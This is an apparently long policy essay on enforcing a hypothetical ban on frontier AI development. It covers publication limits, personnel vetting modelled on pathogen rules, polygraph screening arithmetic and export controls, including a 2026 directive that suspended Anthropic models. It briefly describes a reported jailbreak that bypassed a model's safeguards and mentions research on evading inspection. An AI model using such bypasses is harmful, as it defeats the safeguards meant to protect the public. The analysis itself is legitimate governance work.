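One argument for the NSA's restrictions is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, which some intelligence officials fear, according to VandeHei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such research and when. Delaying publication briefly would also give banks and browser makers time to replace weak encryption before attackers learned how to exploit it.

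Scientists have sometimes accepted restraint without a law. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and scientists generally complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with voluntary guidelines. These allowed most work under safety precautions but ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that researchers may agree to prohibitions when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat.

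Asilomar is a limited precedent for an AI ban. The moratorium lasted less than a year, most of the scientists depended on public grants, and they expected to resume their work. It also restricted experiments but not discussion of them. Withholding publications can alert rivals, as happened after physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from Western journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

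Critics of the NSA's plan argue that other countries will make the same discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working throughout, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead.

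The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust encryption only after experts have tried hard to break it. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement, even though they have restricted their own findings.

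The history of cryptography supports the critics. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. American academics who knew nothing of this work published the same ideas starting in 1976, so secrecy gave the British government a lead of only a few years.

The monopoly argument is weaker against a ban that most countries have joined. The NSA's restrictions would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free, while a treaty would apply to both and try to stop everyone from using the knowledge. A delay of a few years could be valuable if governments used it to find unmonitored chips. States outside the treaty would still be free to do the research, and more of them could afford it if it needed only small computers.

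Goldwasser's argument also fits some kinds of AI research better than others. When someone reveals a weakness in encryption, users can switch to a stronger system. Learning of a way to train a forbidden model with less computing power doesn't help most people protect themselves, and an agency could lower the chip limit after a confidential report. Research on evading inspection is more like cryptography, because outsiders who read about a gap may help inspectors close it.

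## Vetting people for reliability

Limits on publication do little to stop an engineer from explaining a forbidden method to a friend or joining a hidden project. Governments try to identify people who might do this by vetting them in advance. The clearances that the NSA was considering for cryptographers at AI companies are one form of vetting. Another form, used in American biology laboratories, is a closer model for a development ban because it covers thousands of civilian scientists, many of them at universities, whose research is mostly unclassified.

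### How the FBI checks people who handle dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory and ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone. No law stopped him from owning the bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Congress responded with controls on shipping, and extended them to possession and use after someone mailed anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001.

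The rules cover "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten health or agriculture, such as the Ebola virus and ricin. Nobody may have access to one without passing a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines access as the ability to carry, use or get hold of an agent. Cleaners and repair staff therefore need approval too, unless an approved colleague escorts them or the laboratory locks the agents away. The procedure has five steps:

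1. The laboratory's "responsible official", an employee who answers for compliance, asks the programme to approve a named person.
2. The applicant fills in a form and sends it to the FBI with a set of fingerprints.
3. FBI analysts search government databases for matches.
4. The analysts decide whether the applicant fits a disqualifying category and report the result to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture.
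5. That agency grants or refuses access, for up to three years at a time.

The law disqualifies anyone who:

- faces charges for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive or uses illegal drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- is a citizen of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident
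- has a formal finding of mental incompetence or a committal to a mental institution on record
- has a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- works for a terrorist organisation or for the government of a listed country

Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being a foreign agent.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the databases used in the checks, including criminal and court records, immigration files, the no-fly list, Canadian police data, military and veterans' mental health records, and the FBI's own classified files. After approval, the national fingerprint system alerts the FBI if police arrest an approved person, and a Department of Homeland Security system sends similar alerts about those born abroad.

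By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people in a disqualifying category, or about 1 in 177. It was monitoring 10,736 people, roughly twice the 5,000 on the hypothetical AI register, so the method could handle a register of that size.

The low rejection rate is hard to interpret. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reported a similar rate from an earlier count, with 192 rejections among 31,349 applications. Employers may have turned away unsuitable people before they applied, or the test may have been too lenient. The council concluded that the figures could not show whether the process was flawed, because nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied.

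### Judging the whole person

The FBI assesses only whether an applicant fits a category. For the most dangerous pathogens, the government also requires laboratories to use their own judgement. A 2010 executive order directed officials to identify the agents most likely to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage. They chose 13, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and Ebola, and called them Tier 1.

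The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends a "whole person" assessment, in which the laboratory weighs favourable and unfavourable information together. The laboratory may check an applicant's past addresses, jobs, degrees and minor offences, interview the applicant, and ask referees about the applicant's honesty and stability. Afterwards, the Federal Select Agent Program requires continued monitoring and a way for staff to report their own problems or worrying behaviour by colleagues. Managers can let people give up access temporarily, for instance during a long illness.

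Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes go further. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), by the US biosecurity advisory board NSABB, describes their personnel reliability programmes, which may include medical and psychological examinations, credit checks, polygraph tests and random drug tests. Staff usually have to report their own problems and those of colleagues. These programmes are as much about fitness as loyalty, since a tired or drunk technician can cause an accident.

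A security clearance depends more on loyalty and vulnerability to pressure. American officials follow published guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and past handling of secrets. They also consider how long ago something happened and whether the person has changed. The pathogen rules don't allow this for disqualifying facts. About 2.4 million Americans had access to classified information in 2009, so a large clearance system is feasible, though it needs many trained people to make the judgements.

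| System | Who decides | Main evidence | How they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent assessment | CDC or Department of Agriculture, using FBI findings | Government records | Fixed list of disqualifying facts |
| Tier 1 suitability check | The laboratory | Work history, references, conduct | Judgement of the whole person |
| Weapons reliability programme | The programme's managers | Health, drug tests, finances, conduct | Judgement of fitness and trustworthiness |
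| Security clearance | A government agency | Foreign ties, finances, conduct | Guidelines that allow for mitigating circumstances |

A fixed list is quick and predictable, and gives officials little room for prejudice. But it does not cover a person with a clean record whose colleagues are worried about them.

### The Ivins case

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. According to KUNC (2011), an independent panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt.

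A federal judge authorised a second panel, of nine members, to study Ivins's psychiatric history. CBS News reported that the sealed records went back to 1978, two years before Fort Detrick hired him. The panel concluded in 2011 that decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from a clearance and from work with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. Good Morning America quoted the panel as saying that evidence of disqualifying behaviour was in his medical record and available to staff "had it been pursued". The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had not disclosed his illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up on troubling behaviour.

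On this account, the Army failed to look at information it could have obtained, and another database would not have helped. The FBI assessment introduced after the attacks would probably not have stopped Ivins either. The National Research Council explains that the assessment doesn't disqualify people who seek psychiatric treatment voluntarily, and Ivins was not committed involuntarily until July 2008, the month he died.

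However, the panel studied only Ivins, after the FBI had already identified him as the attacker, so its findings cannot show how many scientists with similar records never harmed anyone. Its members rejected the idea that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A psychiatric commentary in *The Hospitalist* warned that Ivins's distasteful traits might convince some readers of his guilt.

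An AI agency that demanded psychiatric records might also discourage researchers who feared losing their careers from getting treatment. The agency would then have less information about the people it was most worried about.

### What the pathogen rules cost

The Ivins anthrax case led to proposals for a national reliability programme covering everyone with access to select agents. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity rejected the idea in 2009. It found very little evidence that the additional tests could identify dangerous insiders, and expected a burdensome programme to drive talented young researchers into other fields or other countries. It also thought isolating scientists from their colleagues might increase the danger. The board preferred attentive managers and a culture in which staff report problems. Investigators had not briefed it on the personnel side of the Ivins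 case, so its report is of limited use on that case.

The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion later that year. It recommended keeping the FBI assessment but letting people appeal on grounds beyond factual error. It decided against adding credit checks, because heavy student debt is a poor indicator of a young scientist's honesty and someone from abroad may have no credit history.

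Dias and colleagues, whose study Morse reviews, tried to measure the effects of the post-2001 laws on research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% |
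| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 35% |

Total output on anthrax and Ebola rose because funding increased, but funding grew much faster than output. New scientists entered the field, although many soon left. If research on these regulated organisms had followed the *Klebsiella* trend, it would have produced about 11 anthrax papers per $1 million instead of 3, and about 9 Ebola papers instead of 6.

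The rules may not explain all of that gap. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse was not a neutral reviewer, because he worked at the CDC and helped design the original controls, but his objections are reasonable. The figures also reflect the whole set of rules, including locks, inventories and paperwork, so vetting may have been a small part of the cost. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI assessment the most effective part of the rules.

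A development ban is meant to reduce some kinds of research, so a fall in output is not always harmful, but it would be if it affected safety research or permitted work on narrow AI. Scientists with the best alternatives would probably leave first, and machine-learning experts have more alternatives than most microbiologists.

### Polygraphs and personality tests

A polygraph records a person's pulse, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes these measurements. The US Department of Energy began giving polygraph tests to some staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories after spying allegations at Los Alamos. It then asked the National Research Council to study the method, and the council published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* in 2003.

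In its 2009 summary of the findings, the National Research Council said polygraphs did better than chance, though far from perfectly, when examiners asked about a specific incident and the person had no training in deception. They were much less reliable for general screening, where examiners ask vaguer questions about a whole career and have to infer future behaviour from answers about the past. The 2003 study acknowledged that polygraphs might still deter bad applicants or prompt confessions even if they could not detect lies accurately, but an agency could gain those benefits only while people believed that polygraphs worked.

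Psychological tests have similar limits. Questionnaires about honesty can help predict ordinary misconduct such as theft, but the council found no research linking their results to the behaviour that worries security officials. A review that the council cites found that mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

*Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* (Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell, 2026) studied people who volunteered for Swedish military training between 2010 and 2017. It compared 650 who later became the subject of a security decision with others who had not. Psychologists' ratings of general functioning did not distinguish the groups, and ratings of suitability for command distinguished them only weakly and inconsistently. Even combined with age, sex and cognitive ability, the ratings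 predicted these decisions poorly.

In 361 of the 650 cases, the main problem arose only after the original screening, about four years later on average. No entry test could have found these problems, which is a good argument for continued checks. Most of the cases involved ordinary crime, especially drugs and violence, so the study offers little guidance on people who break a law out of conviction.

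### Four found and 799 wrongly flagged

Even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people when very few people are guilty. Suppose a register has N people, of whom V intend to break the ban. If a test detects a share d of the violators and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, it flags d × V violators and f × (N − V) innocent people.

The 2003 polygraph study used an example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees, or 16 per cent of them. Applying the same rates to the illustrative register of 5,000, with five intended violators, gives:

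- violators found: 0.8 × 5 = 4
- innocent people flagged: 0.16 × 4,995 = about 799

Only about one flagged person in 200 would be a violator. If each follow-up investigation took one officer two weeks, the 803 cases would occupy more than 30 officers for a year. The fifth violator would have passed the test and might attract less attention as a result.

A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses most of the violators. In the study's example, reducing the false alarms to about 40 people meant missing eight of the ten spies. On the AI register, the same setting would flag about 20 innocent people and find one of five violators.

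Combining several tests helps if their errors are unrelated. Two independent tests with the original error rates would flag about 128 innocent people and still catch three of the five violators on average. Real tests are unlikely to be independent, because a nervous person may do badly on both and a practised liar may do well on both. Screening fewer people is more dependable. If all five violators were among the 500 people with the most sensitive access, the agency could test only that group and flag about 79 innocent people instead of 799.

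These calculations assume that a test to predict who will break the ban would be as accurate as the one in the polygraph example, but nobody has developed such a test.

### Vetting at AI companies

AI companies already have reasons to vet their staff, since a single employee might be able to copy an unreleased model. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export controls, proposes stricter checks for employees with more access. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would also answer questions about foreign contacts, travel and business ties. The few who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. Each company would include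 these rules in its technology control plan.

Grading vetting by access fits the screening arithmetic because it reserves the most intrusive checks for the smallest group, but it would not cover everything of value. TechSpot reported that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the target was conversation, and access to weights is a poor guide to who could record that. The public facts do not show whether more vetting would have made a difference.

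A memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The partnerships may include help with vetting personnel, sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centres. Companies don't have to take part, and the memorandum doesn't set a vetting standard or create a right to challenge a bad result. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision.

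State law is one reason companies might want the help. Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. A counter-espionage specialist told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

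Either change would make vetting easier, but it would also remove a protection against mistakes. A company that receives only a "no" can't tell whether officials found a foreign handler or confused two people with the same name. If hundreds of innocent people are likely to fail the screening, they need to know enough to correct the record.

### Too few people to do the checking

The Pentagon's experience with university research shows that a government can have too few reviewers for the vetting it requires. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that an inspector general found just two people overseeing the vetting of about 27,000 research awards for links to adversaries. If each of them reviewed half the awards in a single year, they would have about nine minutes per award. The Pentagon now plans to screen academics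 by computer.

Government agencies are already using AI for other background checks. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates people for clearances, says AI is cutting the time for checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described AI making many tiny decisions and then passing the result to a human.

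Faster searches would help with a register that needs continuous monitoring, but they do not change the base rate, and cheap screening may tempt an agency to test many more people. David Cattler, who led the clearance agency until September 2025, told Sternstein that automated tools can find patterns in large amounts of data but that human analysts must assess context and intent. Writing a paper with a colleague in China, for example, does not by itself disqualify an American researcher from Pentagon funding. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists. Nearly all the charges were later dropped.

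Enforcers of an AI ban would be short of people who can interpret a warning. An automated system might flag that a former pretraining engineer has rented a cluster of chips, but someone with technical knowledge would then have to find out whether the engineer was training a forbidden model or a warehouse robot.

### When the violator believes in the work

Clearance systems look mainly for people who might turn against their employer because of a foreign government, a debt or a personal crisis. This approach has some basis in the history of espionage. The National Research Council cites a study of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. It found that divided loyalties were the sole motive for 57 per cent of those who began after 1990, compared with less than 20 per cent of those who began earlier. Only one person in the later group spied purely for money.

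Someone who violates the ban may be a loyal citizen with no debts or criminal record who thinks that superintelligence would cure diseases and that the ban is a terrible mistake. This person would pass the FBI assessment and probably qualify for a clearance.

Asking researchers what they think of the ban would flag much of the register, because a belief in building more powerful AI is an ordinary reason to join a frontier company today. It would also be better at finding honest critics than people planning a crime, who would have good reason to lie. American officials have confused the two before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The commission cited his character and associations, but the board that had reviewed his case also held his attitude to the hydrogen bomb against him. The US government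 annulled the decision in 2022.

If many researchers believe in the work, potential violators might be far more common than spies, and a larger share of the people flagged would be real violators. Scher's guess about how much research would survive a ban could mean 50 to 500 violators on the register of 5,000. With 50 violators, the test that catches 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 16 per cent of everyone else would find 40 and wrongly flag 792 people. With 500, it would find 400 and wrongly flag 720, so more than a third of those flagged would be real violators. It would also miss 100 violators, enough for a hidden project.

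A person's conduct is better evidence of reliability than their opinions. Investigators could look for unexplained income, large purchases of computing time, a job that appears to involve no work, or repeated contact with people who sell chips outside the monitored supply. None of these proves an offence, but each gives an officer something specific to ask about. Polygraphs also work better when the questions are about a particular event than when they are about a person's general intentions.

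Reports from colleagues might be less dependable in AI research than in a pathogen laboratory, where microbiologists generally agree that nobody should steal anthrax. Members of an AI team may disagree about whether the banned work is wrong, and those who share a suspect's views would be the least likely to report that person. Colleagues who supported the ban would be more useful, provided they could report a concern without losing their jobs.

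A government that was secretly breaking the ban could use vetting to help hide the violation. It could choose engineers who believed in the project and had no history of complaining, and reject anyone likely to talk to foreign inspectors. Those inspectors should therefore not treat a state's own vetting as evidence that it is complying.

Vetting also gives an agency little control over people who have left the field, because they have no access for it to withdraw. It makes more sense for people who still have access under a ban, such as staff doing controlled research, guards who protect unreleased weights, inspectors, and officials who can open the register. These groups might total a few hundred people, which keeps the number of false alarms manageable.

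An agency could also require two people to approve the most dangerous actions, such as copying model weights or starting a large training run. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, a later NSABB report did not recommend this "two-person rule" for broad use in biology but said that institutions could consider it after weighing the risks and effects. The rule may suit AI better, since computer systems can block a command until a second person confirms it.

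If five of 5,000 approvers were willing to break the ban and the agency paired approvers at random, the chance that both members of a given pair were willing would be less than one in a million. With 500 willing approvers, it would be about one in 100. Approvers who chose their own partners would be much more likely to pair with friends who shared their beliefs, so the agency would have to assign the pairs and change them often.

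## Controlling what foreign nationals may see or be taught

Export-control officials usually begin with a scientist's nationality, which is easier to establish than the conduct and character that vetting agencies try to judge. Under the American deemed-export rule, explaining controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as exporting it to the engineer's own country.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the deemed export rule. The rule applies to conversations as well as files, so it comes closer than most American controls to regulating tacit knowledge. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. Collins found much the same among laser physicists.

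### How a compliance officer applies the rule

A compliance officer deciding whether a foreign employee may join a project starts with the material the employee would see. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code counts too, but object code, the version that a machine runs, doesn't. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published information, catalogue courses and fundamental research. The officer then looks up any remaining material on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. Most technology that isn't on the list needs no licence.

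The officer also has to know what the employee will see and hear. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A telephone call about how to build a machine may therefore be an export, even though walking past the sealed machine is not.

BIS determines a person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. It treats an Indian citizen who became a permanent resident of Britain as British, and a Chinese citizen who later became Canadian as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people granted asylum are exempt. The State Department's weapons rules are stricter because they count every citizenship a person has ever held.

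A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign national if sending it to that person's country would require one and no exception applies. If a British engineer and a Chinese engineer attend the same meeting, the company might therefore need a licence only for the Chinese engineer.

Each application covers one person, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The company sends:

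- copies of the passport, visa and work permit
- a letter that identifies the technology, the place of work and exactly what the person will do ("for research purposes" isn't enough)
- a CV covering education, jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation of any gaps
- a technology control plan

BIS uses this information to judge whether the technology might reach unauthorised users. Its policy is to approve the application if it finds no unacceptable risk and the company accepts the conditions.

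A licence lets one person receive particular technology, and the technology control plan keeps it from others who lack permission. BIS expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A company might use a locked room, restricted folders and a list that managers check before inviting anyone to a meeting.

After approval, the employee certifies in writing that they will not pass on the technology without the permission required by the rules. Every year the company reports changes in the person's job or immigration status. If the person leaves, the company reports why and where they went, if it knows. BIS then ends the reporting duty, so people who resign are no longer tracked under the licence, as with a reactor operator's licence.

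### A Chinese engineer joins an evaluation team

Suppose an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a frontier laboratory's team that tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The engineer has no green card and has never held another citizenship, so the compliance officer applies the rules for China.

Much of the job is unlikely to need a licence. The main difficulty is what the models produce during tests. Someone checking whether a model can help make a nerve agent, for example, tries to get detailed instructions out of it. Khawam and Schnabel argue in their Just Security article on vetting that some outputs may be controlled technology even if the model itself is not. Showing such an output to the engineer would be an export to China. The compliance officer can't classify an output before the model generates it.

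| Task | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| Reading published papers and open-source code | Allow |
| Testing a model's mathematics or writing | Allow, unless the task reveals listed technology |
| Tests that may produce technology on the Commerce Control List | Apply for a licence and keep the engineer away until BIS decides |
| Tests that may produce technical data under the State Department's weapons rules | Exclude the engineer, because the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals |

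Inspecting model weights is harder to classify. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to some weights, but the Trump administration's policy is not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A cautious laboratory would probably limit employees' access to weights anyway, regardless of nationality.

Khawam and Schnabel recommend that the technology control plan include logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Most companies track who opens which files, but those records would miss information that a model generates on demand.

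An American colleague could do all four tasks without an export licence. The engineer could too after getting a green card, even though the engineer's knowledge, family and contacts in China would not have changed.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, available to far fewer customers, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. It was especially good at finding flaws in software. Amazon researchers then reported a possible jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on 12 June.

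At 5.21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The ordinary deemed-export rule depends on the person's country, but this requirement covered Canadians and Britons as well as Chinese citizens. A person close to Anthropic told The Irish Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

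Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its foreign employees also lost access. Anthropic would have had to apply for licences through the ordinary BIS portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If BIS had kept its usual limit of one person per application, the company would have had to file one for every foreign employee.

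Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as covering any foreign national. The deemed-export rule exempts green-card holders, so the licence requirement probably affected fewer employees than that description suggests.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several problems with using the powers this way. Commerce had previously treated weights and source code as technology, but never an AI model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote access to software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was also considering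 a bill to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that the authority did not already cover it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

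Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials said the order was unrelated to that dispute. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

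On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the original restrictions, so the public still couldn't use it.

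Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The withdrawal letter expressly covered deemed exports (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so foreign employees could use both models again.

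The order is a poor test of how well nationality controls keep knowledge from foreigners, because Anthropic shut Americans out too. It does show how hard it is to apply such controls to a widely used product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a foreign employee might use a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent. A company would have to trace these connections as well as check passports. A similar rule for restricted research under a ban would be easier to apply, because it would cover a laboratory's staff rather than millions of customers.

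The effect on research could still be severe. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggests that applying the directive to every laboratory might make frontier development illegal, because so many foreigners work on the models. Supporters of a ban might welcome that result, but a company could avoid the rule by hiring only citizens for the work.

### Passports, contacts and conduct

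Some American politicians want broader exclusions. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to bar Chinese nationals from all national laboratory sites, information and technology. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a large government AI programme. They argued that vetting could overwhelm the department's screeners and would fail to identify members of the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Washington Times (2026). They also said Beijing could force even scientists with no government ties to hand over what they had learned.

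Cotton and Senator Mike Lee repeated the request in June with figures for the 2025 fiscal year. IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that these included about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. In 2025 the two senators had introduced the GATE Act, which would restrict access by nationals of adversarial countries.

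The senators' argument about compulsion is stronger than their figures. The figures count how many people had access, not how many misused it, and much of the laboratories' research is unclassified. Vetting is weak against compulsion because someone with an excellent record could come under pressure later. But a scientist of any nationality can be pressured through relatives. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be as vulnerable as a Chinese colleague, and a nationality rule covers only the colleague.

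Khawam and Schnabel would base decisions on contacts and conduct, with closer checks on people who have more sensitive access. They want the government to publish a clear framework instead of leaving companies to infer the rules from letters to a single firm. BIS already has a model for this in its rules for companies outside the United States. Such a company can share technology it is authorised to hold with some foreign employees if it screens them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. These contacts include regular travel to those countries and having a home, a salary or business relationships there.

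The definition also includes recent or continuing contact with nationals of those countries. Read literally, it could cover every Chinese researcher who calls home. BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts poses a risk. Unless an agency discounted ordinary family ties, screening for contacts would exclude nearly the same people as screening by passport.

The AI industry has mostly opposed nationality bans. Before June, officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but companies' objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI, according to reporting cited by Just Security. After the Anthropic letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued for hiring the best people from anywhere. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, quoted by PYMNTS, wanted a formal process instead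 of one-off licences. AI companies have a financial interest in recruiting widely, but unclear rules also hurt employees, who may lose access to their work without warning.

Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, made a different objection. She told The Irish Times that export controls were a poor response to a flaw in a model's safeguards, partly because they cut off allied governments that needed the model for cyber defence. Her criticism applies less to a development ban, under which the state may want to contain the knowledge itself.

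### Controls in Britain, Japan and Australia

Britain checks many foreign researchers before they arrive. The Foreign Office is responsible for the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007. Nationals of most countries need a certificate before starting postgraduate study in certain sensitive subjects, and since 2021 the scheme has also covered researchers. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other partner countries are exempt. Applicants describe their education, employment, funding and proposed work. A certificate covers a particular course or project, so someone who changes topic may need another.

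Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures the Guardian obtained. Part of the increase came after Britain widened coverage to include advanced conventional weapons technology in 2020 and researchers in 2021. The figures don't show how many rejected applicants would have misused what they learned. A refusal may have little effect if the applicant can study the same subject in another country.

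Japan changed its rules in May 2022. Previously, a foreigner who took a job with a Japanese employer or had lived in Japan for six months generally counted as a resident, and sharing technology with residents needed no export licence. The trade ministry now treats a resident as foreign for this purpose if the person:

- works under the control of a foreign government or company through an employment or similar contract
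- receives a large benefit from a foreign government, such as a quarter or more of their annual income
- acts in Japan on a foreign government's instructions

These tests apply to Japanese citizens as well as foreigners. They still depend on a foreign connection, so a Japanese engineer working for a Japanese company would be free to teach a Japanese colleague. But unlike the American deemed-export rule, they would cover a citizen secretly paid by a foreign state.

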